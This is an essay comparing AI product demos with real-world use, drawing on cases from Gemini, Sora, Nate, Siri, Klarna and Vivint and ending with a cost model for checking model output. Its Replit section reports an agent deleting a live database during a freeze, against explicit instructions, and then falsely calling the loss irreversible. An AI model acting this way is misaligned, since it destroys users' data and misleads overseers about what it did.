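Google had disclosed some of this. In a footnote on the film (reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*), it said it had reduced the delays and shortened the replies. It also explained how it made the film in a blog post published the same day. But a viewer who read only the footnote would have imagined a slower version of the same conversation, when no spoken conversation had taken place.

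Google's staff defended the film. Sissie Hsiao, then the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot, said it was "completely real" and that the prompts and responses were genuine, Fortune (2023) reported. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led Gemini, also called the prompts and outputs real. He said the film illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and was made "to inspire developers", according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023).

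The film can be misleading even if these defences are accurate. The model didn't have to work out which moments of the footage mattered, because a person picked the still frames, and it didn't have to understand speech, because a person typed the prompts.

Four months later the abilities in the film were "still nowhere close to reality", according to Gizmodo's *Google's Gemini Demo* (2024). In May 2025 Google let all Android and iPhone users talk live with Gemini about whatever their phone's camera saw. The film showed abilities Gemini didn't have in 2023, but they were roughly what Google was selling a year and a half later.

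### A short film made with Sora

*Air Head* is a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. The Toronto production company Shy Kids made it in 2024 with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which was not yet on sale. Patrick Cederberg, who handled post-production, described the work in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024).

The team generated hundreds of clips of 10 to 20 seconds each for a film that uses about a minute and a half of footage. Cederberg guessed that they made 300 times as much footage as they used, but warned that his maths was bad. His guess is probably too high, since it implies seven and a half hours of footage, or at least 1,350 clips of 20 seconds. Even if the true ratio were a third of his guess, the team would have discarded 99% of the footage.

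Sora had no way to keep a character the same from one shot to the next. The balloon sometimes came out in the wrong colour or with a face on it, and the team removed the faces by hand. Many clips came out in slow motion for no known reason, so the team changed their speed. Sora kept the balloon in view instead of tilting the camera up to it from the man's jeans, so the team generated a tall picture and cropped it to create the movement.

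Cederberg estimated that asking for a camera pan worked about six times in ten. He compared the control for timing actions within a clip to a slot machine. A film-maker can work with a 60% success rate if attempts are independent, because three tries yield at least one pan 94% of the time. Viewers can't tell how many attempts a shot took.

OpenAI at first presented films like "Air Head" as made with Sora and did not mention post-production, according to heise online's *Sora's "Air Head"*. But on the page where it shows the film, OpenAI says that the artists edited their videos and were free to modify what Sora generated. OpenAI opened Sora to paying subscribers in December 2024.

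Shy Kids never hid any of the work, and their account also supports a favourable reading. Three people finished the film in one and a half to two weeks, which the German broadcaster DW called incredibly fast for an animated film. *Air Head* shows the output of Sora together with three experienced film-makers who could throw away nearly everything it generated. That makes it a fairly good guide for another film-maker, but a poor one for someone who expects to type a sentence and get a finished scene.

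### The shopping app Nate

Nate was a New York startup whose app promised to buy anything from any online shop. A user buying trainers would press "buy", and AI would choose the size, fill in the address and pay. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, for fraud. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he raised over $42 million from investors while contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders by hand.

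In February 2020 an investor asked how often a human had to step in. Saniger replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. According to the SEC, people were processing virtually every order at the time. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told him in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

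The SEC also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during Nate's demos for potential investors, so that test purchases would go through. He allegedly gave the engineers a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses as well, so that staff could quickly complete any orders those people placed later. According to the SEC, an employee of one investment fund had bought something through the app before the fund invested $4 million.

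That employee tried the product, as a careful buyer should, but the test measured the app and its hidden workers together. Three hundred successful purchases in a row would have supported a 99% success rate for that combination without showing how well the software worked. Timing the orders might have exposed the workers, since Saniger allegedly told another fund that an average order took ten seconds, much less than a person would need. An investor could also have asked for the internal record of how many orders the software completed alone. Saniger restricted access to that record and told staff that the figures were a trade secret, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, which brought criminal charges at the same time.

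According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology could never complete purchases "consistently". An honest company could also end up with an unreliable prototype, but it would have to tell its investors.

Nate closed in January 2023, after a June 2022 news report cast doubt on its technology. The fraud charges against Saniger, its former CEO, are allegations, and he pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

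Hidden operators also have an honest use. Designers sometimes use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person plays the part of a machine that doesn't exist yet, to find out how people would use it. The designers know that a person is operating the machine.

### Experiments and displays

People had good reasons to trust demonstrations long before software. Shapin (1984), a historian of science, studied how Robert Boyle won acceptance for his air-pump experiments around 1660. Boyle reached a public much larger than the few people in the room, partly by writing reports so detailed that readers could feel they had been there. He included experiments that had failed, which made the successful ones more believable. Modern product demos also have witnesses, but they leave out the failures.

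The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes experiments from displays of virtuosity in *Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity* (1988). Researchers run an experiment because they don't know what will happen, and they often argue afterwards about what the result means. A display of virtuosity is a practised performance by people who already know how it will turn out. Problems arise when the public mistakes a display for an experiment.

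Collins's main example was a train crash staged in July 1984, when Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a 239-ton train at 100 miles an hour into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel by rail. The flask survived, and millions of people saw the crash on television. Collins and Pinch (2002) recount in *Crash!* that the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, then said that people who still doubted were "not going to be convinced by anything". The crash was one of a series of tests that also included dropping and crushing flasks, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*. The engineers were drawing on the whole series, while the television viewers saw only the crash.

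A single crash can be reasonable evidence about a steel flask because engineers understand why steel withstands an impact and can calculate what would happen at another speed or angle. Nobody can make such a calculation for a language model, where a change of wording may change the result. People used to machines that work the same way every time are likely to treat a chatbot demo as the same kind of evidence as the crash.

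Public tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. In December 1984 the US Federal Aviation Administration crashed an empty airliner carrying kerosene with an additive meant to prevent fireballs. The aircraft came down badly and burned, and television viewers concluded that the additive had failed. Some engineers thought it had made the fire less severe. Collins used the crash as his second example because the organisers had planned a demonstration and ended up with an experiment.

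Commercial software demos resemble theatre. Interviews with experienced presenters and their audiences have shown that the presenter acts out an imaginary user's working day with invented data, while the audience imagines its own staff in that role. Some presenters simulated or exaggerated functions. Other distortions were subtler, such as when a presenter's route through the software happened to avoid its faults, or when the presenter seemed more like an ordinary user than they were. Audiences know they are watching a performance, but they can't tell which parts of the demo are staged.

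Distance from the work also makes people more confident. In a study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that the people surest of the technology were those who relied on it without building it. Its builders knew about the problems, and its opponents distrusted everyone involved. Executives who buy software after seeing a demo belong to the confident group. If the allegations against Saniger are true, he put most of his employees in that group too.

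In *The Problem with Product Demos*, the design researcher Sam Ladner traces demos back to Michael Faraday's public lectures and calls the modern version a fiction that harms the product's design. That seems too sweeping, since a team preparing a demo often finds faults it would otherwise have missed. But a team can also spend months polishing the few cases it plans to show.

### Promises that others must act on

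Claude Rosental, a French sociologist who has studied demos in Silicon Valley and European research programmes, argues in *The Demonstration Society* (2021) and earlier work that demos are a way of doing business as well as a means of persuasion. Presenters use them to watch how the audience reacts, recruit partners and show funders that a project is still moving. This helps explain why demos survive even though experienced buyers discount them. A buyer who doesn't fully believe a demo may still gain a useful contact or decide to pay for a trial.

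The sociologist Harro van Lente argued in the 1990s that a technological promise turns into a requirement once enough people accept it. Researchers promise that something will be possible, funders and managers put the promise on an agenda, and the researchers then have to deliver it. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, describes expectations as performative, meaning that they help bring about the future they describe by attracting money and binding people to roles. The usual example is Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers planned to meet it partly because they expected their rivals to do the same.

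Vinyals's remark about inspiring developers fits this account, because the Gemini film encouraged other people to start building for abilities that Google expected to have later. Something similar can happen inside a company when an executive sees the refund assistant answer one question and announces a launch date. The team then has to ship something by that date, whatever the test results.

A weakness of this account is that it fits success and failure equally well. Promises drew money to Moore's law and, according to the SEC, to Nate. The account explains why people act on a demo, but a buyer needs other evidence to judge whether the promise is a good one.

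### Does hype follow a cycle?

Many people in the industry expect a new technology to disappoint and then recover. Gartner, a research and consulting firm, has published its "hype cycle" since 1995. In it, a new technology attracts attention, rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then slowly recovers to a plateau of ordinary, productive use. Shome and colleagues mention in passing technologies at the peak of their hype cycle, as if every technology had one.

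The evidence for the full sequence is weak. In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000, which had featured more than 200 technologies. Over 50 appeared in only one year. Only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the stages in even roughly the expected order. In August 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a slump. Of those that did slump, it estimated that six in ten never recovered.

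In 2013, van Lente and two colleagues compared the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity and found that it took a different shape in each case. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert reviewed the research on the hype cycle model in 2016 and found the results inconsistent.

Part of the difficulty is that Gartner's vertical axis, expectations, has no agreed unit. Analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement, so an observer can nearly always say that a struggling product is in the trough. The curve may also seem convincing partly because of the selection effect that makes demos look good, since people remember the technologies that recovered, such as the internet after the 2000 crash, and forget the ones that vanished.

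The first half of the curve is more accurate than the second. Striking demos often raise expectations above what a product can deliver, and disappointment often follows. But a failed pilot is not a sign that recovery is on its way.

### The case for demos

A demo is good evidence that something can be done at all. One genuine success proves that the success rate is above zero, which matters for a task that no machine has managed before. It may help a research team choose which approach to pursue, or persuade a funder to pay for the 300 trials. *Demonstrating Interaction* (Reyes-Cruz, Fischer and Reeves, 2022) describes demos as a staple of technology design, especially for showing prototypes. The purpose of a prototype is to let people react before the expensive work begins.

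Demos are also fair evidence for uses that resemble them. A film editor who can discard 99 clips and keep one works much as Shy Kids did. The refund assistant gets one attempt per customer, so a demo picked from many takes is much weaker evidence of how it will perform for the shop.

The most famous demo in computing is the strongest example on this side. On 9 December 1968, Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute spent 90 minutes at a San Francisco conference showing a system called NLS. The audience saw a mouse, links between documents, and two people in different cities editing the same text while talking over a video link. The system was real and Engelbart ran it live, so the demo was much better evidence than the Gemini film. Engelbart still had some of the usual advantages of a presenter. He had invented the system and chosen every example, and a team of engineers in San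 Francisco and Menlo Park kept the connections running.

People cite Engelbart's demo, rather than the equally confident demos of the period that led to no products, because its ideas eventually reached the market. Even so, he was right about what was possible. Researchers at Xerox, some of whom had worked for him, developed the ideas further in the 1970s. Xerox began selling the Star, a mouse-driven office computer, in 1981, and Apple released the Macintosh in 1984. His own system, NLS, never found a large market, partly because it took so long to learn.

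## What happened when announced products and pilots met users

People who saw Engelbart demonstrate NLS could not take it home. Many of the agents that companies have demonstrated since 2024 are on sale, so researchers can test them with new users.

### Two advertised agents and 31 beginners

Shome and colleagues first collected 102 consumer products marketed as agents, whether or not they really worked as agents, and recorded what the marketing promised. The promises fell into three groups: operating other software on the user's behalf, making things such as slides and websites, and doing research or giving advice. The researchers then tested one task of each kind, asking participants to plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or find out how best to spend $2,000 on their own development. Each person tried two tasks with Operator or Manus, had 20 minutes for each, and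 talked aloud while working.

Most participants completed these deliberately simple tasks, and one said the slides would have taken weeks to make by hand. Participants also rated the agents on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, on which 68 is about average. Average ratings ranged from 70 for making slides with Operator to 91 for making them with Manus. Yet 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website's bot detection blocking the agent. Some rated an agent favorably even after it had stalled, which may partly reflect its novelty.

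The researchers sorted the difficulties into five barriers:

- The agents did not match people's idea of what they could do. Some users typed only the first step of a task, expecting to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job.
- The agents presumed trust they had not earned. Operator asked people to sign in to their Google accounts, and one participant complained that an agent had planned a hotel stay without asking about beds or views.
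- The agents did not adapt to different ways of working together. Some people wanted to shape every slide and others wanted only the result. Several asked for a pause or stop button, and several thought it quicker to start again than to ask for a correction.
- Communicating with the agents took a lot of effort. The progress logs buried the important steps, and people struggled to put preferences into words, such as how they weigh flight times against frequent-flyer miles.
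- The agents were poor at judging their own progress. Operator often froze without an error message, and some users blamed their own computers or their own ignorance. Manus recommended courses that did not exist.

Only some of these problems come from inaccurate model output. A more accurate model would invent fewer courses, but a user who cannot tell a frozen agent from a slow one would still not know when to step in.

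The study had no comparison group doing the tasks by hand or with an ordinary chatbot, so it does not show whether the agents saved anyone time. The participants were all in the US, and their experience with chatbots probably made them better at using the agents than the average customer. OpenAI has since folded Operator into ChatGPT, and some of the faults may no longer occur.

### Siri, from the 2024 video to the 2026 release

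In June 2024 Apple showed a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, that was meant to search a user's messages and email, take account of what was on the screen, and carry out actions inside apps. Apple advertised these features on television and made them a main selling point of the iPhone 16. In March 2025 it postponed them indefinitely.

Robby Walker, a senior director in charge of Siri, told staff that month that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), The Star's reprint of a Bloomberg report that relied on unnamed insiders. If requests succeed or fail independently, someone who makes five a day would have no failures on about one day in three at the 80% rate, and about one day in eight at the two-thirds rate. At the same meeting, Walker showed examples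 of Siri finding his driving licence number, picking out photos of a child and editing an email. A system with an 80% success rate would get three such requests right about half the time, even without rehearsal.

Accounts differ on how close the 2024 video was to a real product. Bloomberg reported that Apple had only a barely working prototype and that the video was a mock-up. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told Ulanoff (2025), in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*, that a first version was working and that Apple had been highly confident of shipping it by December or the following spring. Both accounts fit a system that handled some requests and not others. Federighi said Apple spent months improving that version, concluded that its architecture could not reach the necessary quality, and moved to a second architecture. He added that Apple would not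 give another release date until the new version was good enough in-house.

Apple's early promotion led to a class action accusing it of false advertising, which the company agreed to settle for $250 million, Gioino (2026) reported in *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn't deliver*. The settlement doesn't establish that the accusation was true.

Apple announced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 and this time let developers test the features the same day, so outsiders did not have to rely on a video. The public release came with iOS 27 on 14 September (9to5Mac, *iOS 27*). Apple had said beforehand that even the launch version would be a beta (MacRumors, *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released*, 2026). The first release covered only devices set to English. Apple also withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the European Union and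 from all devices in China (Apple, 2026). Google's Gemini models helped to train it (Engadget, *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14*, 2026).

It is unclear how much of the earlier work on Siri survived. Federighi denied in 2025 that Apple was starting again, but Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri, said in June 2026 that the company had torn it down and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*).

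Early users report that Siri now does what Apple advertised, but not every time. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the podcaster podfeet (2026) asked Siri whether she had ever given money to an app called Blip, and within seconds it found a thank-you email from July 2025. She also found Siri "very hit or miss" on her walks. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, quotes the reviewer Federico Viticci, who thought the underlying models were worse than the competition but valued Siri's ability to act inside Apple's apps in ways that no outside agent can. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, still found inconsistent bugs in November. These are individual impressions, and Apple's announcement gave no success rate to compare with Walker's.

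### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit sells a service that lets people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent more than a week building an application with it and posted about his progress. At first he was delighted and called it addictive. Then the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The agent wrote that the deletion could not be undone, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it.

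When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries returned nothing, and news stories repeated this as a confession. A language model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The command log is better evidence, and it records a destructive command run against the live database during a freeze.

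Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within days he announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent building a new feature would not be working on the database customers use. He also promised a simpler way to restore from backups and a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing the code. Lemkin's instruction had only made a deletion less likely, whereas separate databases protect customers' records even if the agent makes the same mistake during development.

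The incident did not stop Replit's growth. In September 2025 the company announced that its annualised revenue had risen from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year.

### Customer service at Klarna and Vivint

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of its customer-service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with eleven before, and were as satisfied as those who dealt with human agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

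Fifteen months later Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in these decisions and that "what you end up having is lower quality". Klarna began hiring people again, starting with a very small trial of remote workers, so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, which still handled about two-thirds of enquiries. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing work equivalent to that of 853 staff.

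This does not prove that AI customer service failed, as some reports claimed, and the later figure does not prove that it succeeded, as others claimed. Klarna published no error rate, and its comparison of chat times is hard to interpret because the harder cases probably went to people. Klarna mainly changed the staffing around the assistant.

A failure at Vivint, a US home-security company, is easier to trace to the model. Vivint used Salesforce's Agentforce software to support its 2.5 million customers. It told the agent to send a satisfaction survey after each conversation, but the agent sometimes didn't send one, for reasons nobody could explain. The Information reported in December 2025 that Salesforce and Vivint had fixed this with "deterministic triggers", so ordinary software now sends the survey every time. A Salesforce executive told the publication that models start skipping instructions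 when given more than about eight.

### MIT's 95%

The most quoted figure on failed pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA, an MIT Media Lab group that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In August, Fortune covered it under a headline saying that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects. They counted a tool as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A pilot that saved time would not qualify if nobody had noticed or measured the effect.

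The larger problem with the headline figure is its denominator. For tools built for a specific task, 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had reached successful use. The 5% is a share of all the organisations, most of which never ran a pilot. Of those that did, about one in four succeeded, so their failure rate was about 75%, which is still bad but lower than the headline suggests. For general-purpose chatbots, the report put successful use at about 40%.

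The researchers said their numbers were directionally accurate and based on interviews rather than company accounts. They blamed the failures mostly on tools that do not remember feedback or adapt to a company's routines. They may be right, but they also hope to fill that gap with their own project.

### Gartner's forecast of cancelled projects

In June 2025 Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. This figure is an analysts' forecast, not a count of cancellations. Gartner's press release also included a January 2025 poll of 3,412 attendees of a Gartner webinar about how much their organisations were investing in agentic AI. Readers can easily mistake the poll for the basis of the 40% figure, but it didn't cover cancellations.

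Some details changed as others repeated the figures. Gartner reported that 31% of the poll's respondents were waiting to see or were unsure. ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?* described all of them as planning to wait until the technology had developed.

It is also hard to know whether 40% is high without a base rate. The Standish Group's much-criticised 1994 survey found that companies cancelled 31% of ordinary software projects before completion. Cancelling a cheap experiment that isn't working is good management, so the forecast could come true even if agents were doing well overall.

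A survey of what firms have already done is better evidence, though it has the same problem of interpretation. S&P Global Market Intelligence reported in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. It surveyed about 1,000 managers in North America and Europe.

### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

In August 2026 the technology publication VentureBeat asked 140 of its readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. Among those whose organisations used autonomous agents, 56% already allowed this for some changes or were working to allow it within a year. Plumb (2026) reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the July figure was 75%.

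The 56% combines the 32% of firms that already allowed such changes with the 24% that were planning to. These figures measure how much freedom firms are willing to give their agents, not how often the agents fail. That freedom could fall because agents performed badly or because firms got better at managing them.

The comparison between months is unreliable too. Each survey drew a separate, self-selected group. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so the changed mix of job titles does not explain the drop. But in the same surveys, use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in one month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so it is more likely that the two groups differed in ways job titles do not capture.

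VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (23 July 2026) put the share at two-thirds across 157 enterprises, which further complicates the series. If that figure includes organisations without agents, the comparable August figure is 47%. If it comes from an earlier survey than the 75% figure, the share rose before it fell.

The wording of a question can affect the answer even more. In the same month as VentureBeat's August survey, Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported a finding by Caylent, a cloud consultancy, that 98% of business leaders would let agents make changes to live systems under specific conditions. Almost anyone can imagine a condition strict enough to agree to. In a July 2025 survey by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, 603 leaders were asked instead what they trusted agents with. Of these, 43% chose only limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted agents to supervised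 or non-core work, according to Fortune (2025). The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored that survey.

In VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release recalled at least one agent or language-model feature in the past year that passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer. This figure is more useful than the headline one because it concerns actual failures, though an organisation running a hundred agents is far more likely to have seen a failure than one running two.

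### Which failures were the model's fault

A model that made no mistakes would have avoided the trouble at Vivint, where the agent was skipping an instruction. It would also have prevented the trouble at Replit, but so would separate databases. Siri's case is mixed, because its success rate was too low, but Federighi blamed the architecture, which connects the model to search and apps, as much as the model itself.

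Many abandoned pilots would have failed even with a perfect model. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, found that 88% of its AI proofs of concept had never reached wide use. Its remedy was a shared platform where all its teams could build and run agents without starting each project from scratch. Data is a common obstacle. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years merging customer records and replacing old systems before it launched an agent for supporters. Even a flawless model would give a fan the wrong answer if the club held two conflicting records of the same season ticket.

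Firms abandoned other projects because the goals were unclear, a problem that a better model can't fix. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports a survey in which more than half of firms had abandoned AI projects for this reason.

The categories overlap, however, and problems caused by model error can be recorded under another category. Suppose the refund assistant costs ten cents a reply, but a clerk paid $30 an hour needs two minutes to check each one, which adds a dollar. If the shop then drops the assistant, its managers will record the reason as cost, although they would not need the clerk if the assistant were reliable enough.

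Another reason surveys are an unreliable guide to causes is that the companies paying for them often sell the remedy. Jitterbit (2026), which sells software for connecting business systems, names integration as one of two critical ingredients for success. Dynatrace sells observability software, which monitors other software as it runs, and its *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* concludes that observability should become "a foundational control layer". Their customers may well have problems with integration and monitoring, but the surveys can't show that these matter more than other problems.

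### Products that people went on using

The same sources also report successes. Dynatrace found that half of agent projects were in production for limited uses or single departments, and another 23% were in mature use across the company. Jitterbit's average respondent had 28 agents deployed and expected 40 by the end of the year. Vendors' surveys probably over-represent enthusiasts, as do the company accounts that Lorica collected, which he says deserve some scepticism. In one of those accounts, technicians at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, use an agent to ask questions about live equipment data. The agent cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds in an internal benchmark. *The GenAI Divide* reported that employees at over 90% of the companies it studied used personal chatbots for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought official subscriptions. Many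 of the firms counted as getting no return therefore had staff who found the tools useful enough to bring in on their own.

Coding assistants are the clearest case of wide and lasting use, partly because subscribers pay monthly and can cancel. Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying subscribers to GitHub Copilot in January 2026, 75% more than a year before. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became generally available in May 2025, and its annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 51% of the professionals said they used AI tools every day.

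A tool's revenue shows that customers value it, but not how much work it saves. The research organisation METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up, but its estimates were too uncertain to settle the matter. One reason was that 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

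These developers did not rely on the tools to be right. In the Stack Overflow survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI output and 33% trusted it. The most common complaint was about answers that were almost right.

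## Choosing tasks in which errors are cheap

Many developers keep using coding assistants whose answers they distrust. This is reasonable if they can easily notice and discard wrong suggestions, which depends on the task as well as the model. Machine translation researchers worked this out more than thirty years ago, when their software was far worse than today's models.

### Uses for bad translations

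In *Good Applications for Crummy Machine Translation* (1991; published in a journal in 1993), Church and Hovy argue that how to evaluate translation software depends on what people will use the translations for, and they advise choosing the application first. In their view, a good application sets reasonable expectations, makes economic sense and appeals to its intended users. It should also use the machine's strengths without competing with human ones, make clear to users what the system can and cannot do, and lead the field towards a sensible long-term goal.

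Extensive post-editing, the most obvious application, did badly on nearly all of these. In this approach, software writes a draft and a professional translator corrects it until it reads like human work. In an evaluation of Taum-Aviation, a Canadian system, the translation step cost 21% less by machine than by hand, but revising the result cost more than twice as much as revising a human translation. With preparation and proofreading included, the machine route cost 26% more.

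The Canadian government's trial of another system, Weidner, went no better. Translators working from scratch were almost twice as fast as those correcting the software's drafts. Even after the evaluators left out the machine's running time, text entry and some of the dictionary work, the drafts made the job 5% slower. One text contained a long list of crop varieties, and the software put a French article in front of nearly every name, so the translator had to delete the articles one by one. When the trial ended, no participant wanted to keep using Weidner for the same texts.

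Rough translation found users among people who only wanted the gist. From 1963 to 1973, a system developed at Georgetown University supplied uncorrected translations to scientists at the Euratom research centre in Italy and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Its users judged about 21% of the text unintelligible and said it took almost twice as long to read as an English original. Yet 96% had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so, and 87% preferred it to a human translation that took three times as long to arrive. They knew the translations were rough and had learned the system's habits, such as writing "waterfalls" for "cascades". They could also drop a dull paper without wasting a translator's work. These figures probably overstate the service's appeal, since they come from people who had chosen to use it.

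Many translators at the European Commission disliked correcting machine translations to a standard they would put their names to, so the Commission offered a quick correction, at four or five pages an hour, to readers who would accept lower quality in return for speed. Of 35 translators, 13 volunteered to do this, knowing that they could stop if they did not enjoy it. *Translation, Theory and Technology* describes clients who use rough translations as a filter, requesting them for a batch of documents and then paying for a proper translation of the one or two that matter.

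Other builders narrowed the subject instead. Meteo, which translated Canadian weather forecasts, was handling about 20 million words a year by 1991, with a reported success rate of 97%. Forecasts have a small vocabulary and repeat the same sentence patterns. Church and Hovy doubted that many other subjects were both so limited and so useful. According to *Automating Knowledge Acquisition for Machine Translation* (Knight, 1997), some researchers went on building systems for narrow subjects such as heavy-equipment manuals, while others gave up on automatic translation and wrote software to assist human translators.

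### What a check is worth

The same reasoning works for any model output, and simple arithmetic makes it precise. Suppose an output is right with probability p. A right output is worth V, and a wrong one that nobody catches costs L. An output that nobody checks is then worth, on average,

$$pV-(1-p)L$$

Now suppose that a check costs c and catches a share d of the errors. A caught error does no harm, but it earns nothing either. A checked output is worth

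$$pV-(1-p)(1-d)L-c$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays when

$$c<(1-p)\,d\,L$$

The right-hand side is the average loss that the check prevents.

Suppose the shop's assistant is right 90% of the time, and a right output is worth 10. An uncaught error might cost only 5 if the assistant drafts a reply that a clerk will rewrite anyway, but 500 if it pays refunds. A check costs 2 and catches nine errors in ten, and doing either job by hand costs 6.

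| | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, unchecked | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Draft, checked | 6.95 | 7.79 |
| Refund, unchecked | −41 | −0.2 |
| Refund, checked | 2 | 6.8 |
| Either job, done by hand | 4 | 4 |

With the weaker model, the unchecked draft is worth more than twice as much as the one written by hand. Checking it would waste money, because the check costs 2 and prevents an average loss of only 0.45. The unchecked refund loses a lot of money. Checking it produces a small gain, but the shop would still do better to pay refunds by hand. That remains true even if the clerk redoes by hand every refund that the check catches, which adds only 0.36 to the gain.

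The better model changes the answer for refunds, since a checked refund is now worth 6.8. The shop should still check refunds, because an unchecked one loses money on average. It should stop checking only when the model is right more than about 99.6% of the time.

Improving the model is not the only way to make the assistant's refunds worthwhile. If the model stays 90% accurate but the clerk's check catches 98% of errors instead of 90%, a checked refund is worth 6. If the shop instead lets the assistant pay only small refunds, so that the worst loss is 50, a checked refund is worth 6.5, and even an unchecked one is worth as much as a refund handled by hand.

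The shop cannot know these numbers exactly, and L is the hardest to estimate because the worst errors are rare and may lead to a lawsuit. The estimated value of a checked refund is also right only if the clerk is as careful on the thousandth refund as on the first.

### How long to keep looking

The formula treats the catch rate d as fixed, but a checker who spends longer finds more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search, borrowing from wartime work on finding ships and submarines. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within t minutes is

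$$d(t)=1-e^{-t/\kappa}$$

Each extra minute of checking catches less than the one before. A sensible checker stops when another minute would prevent less than a minute's worth of later trouble. Working this through gives a threshold error rate,

$$q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{\text{cost of a missed error}-\text{cost of repairing a caught one}}$$

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair if caught and 600 to undo if missed, so checking saves time only if the model errs on more than 5/590 of tasks, or about 0.85%. The best checking time is about 12 minutes per task if the model errs on 10% of tasks, and under a minute if it errs on 1%.

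In both cases, errors get past the checker in 0.85% of tasks. In this model of checking, a better generative model speeds up the work without reducing the number of errors that escape until its error rate falls below the threshold, because the checker responds by checking less. Making errors quicker to find lowers the threshold, so fewer escape. A team that wants fewer errors to reach customers may therefore gain more by showing the source beside each figure than by buying a more accurate model.

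This result depends on the checker knowing the true error rate. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes the model is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are found.

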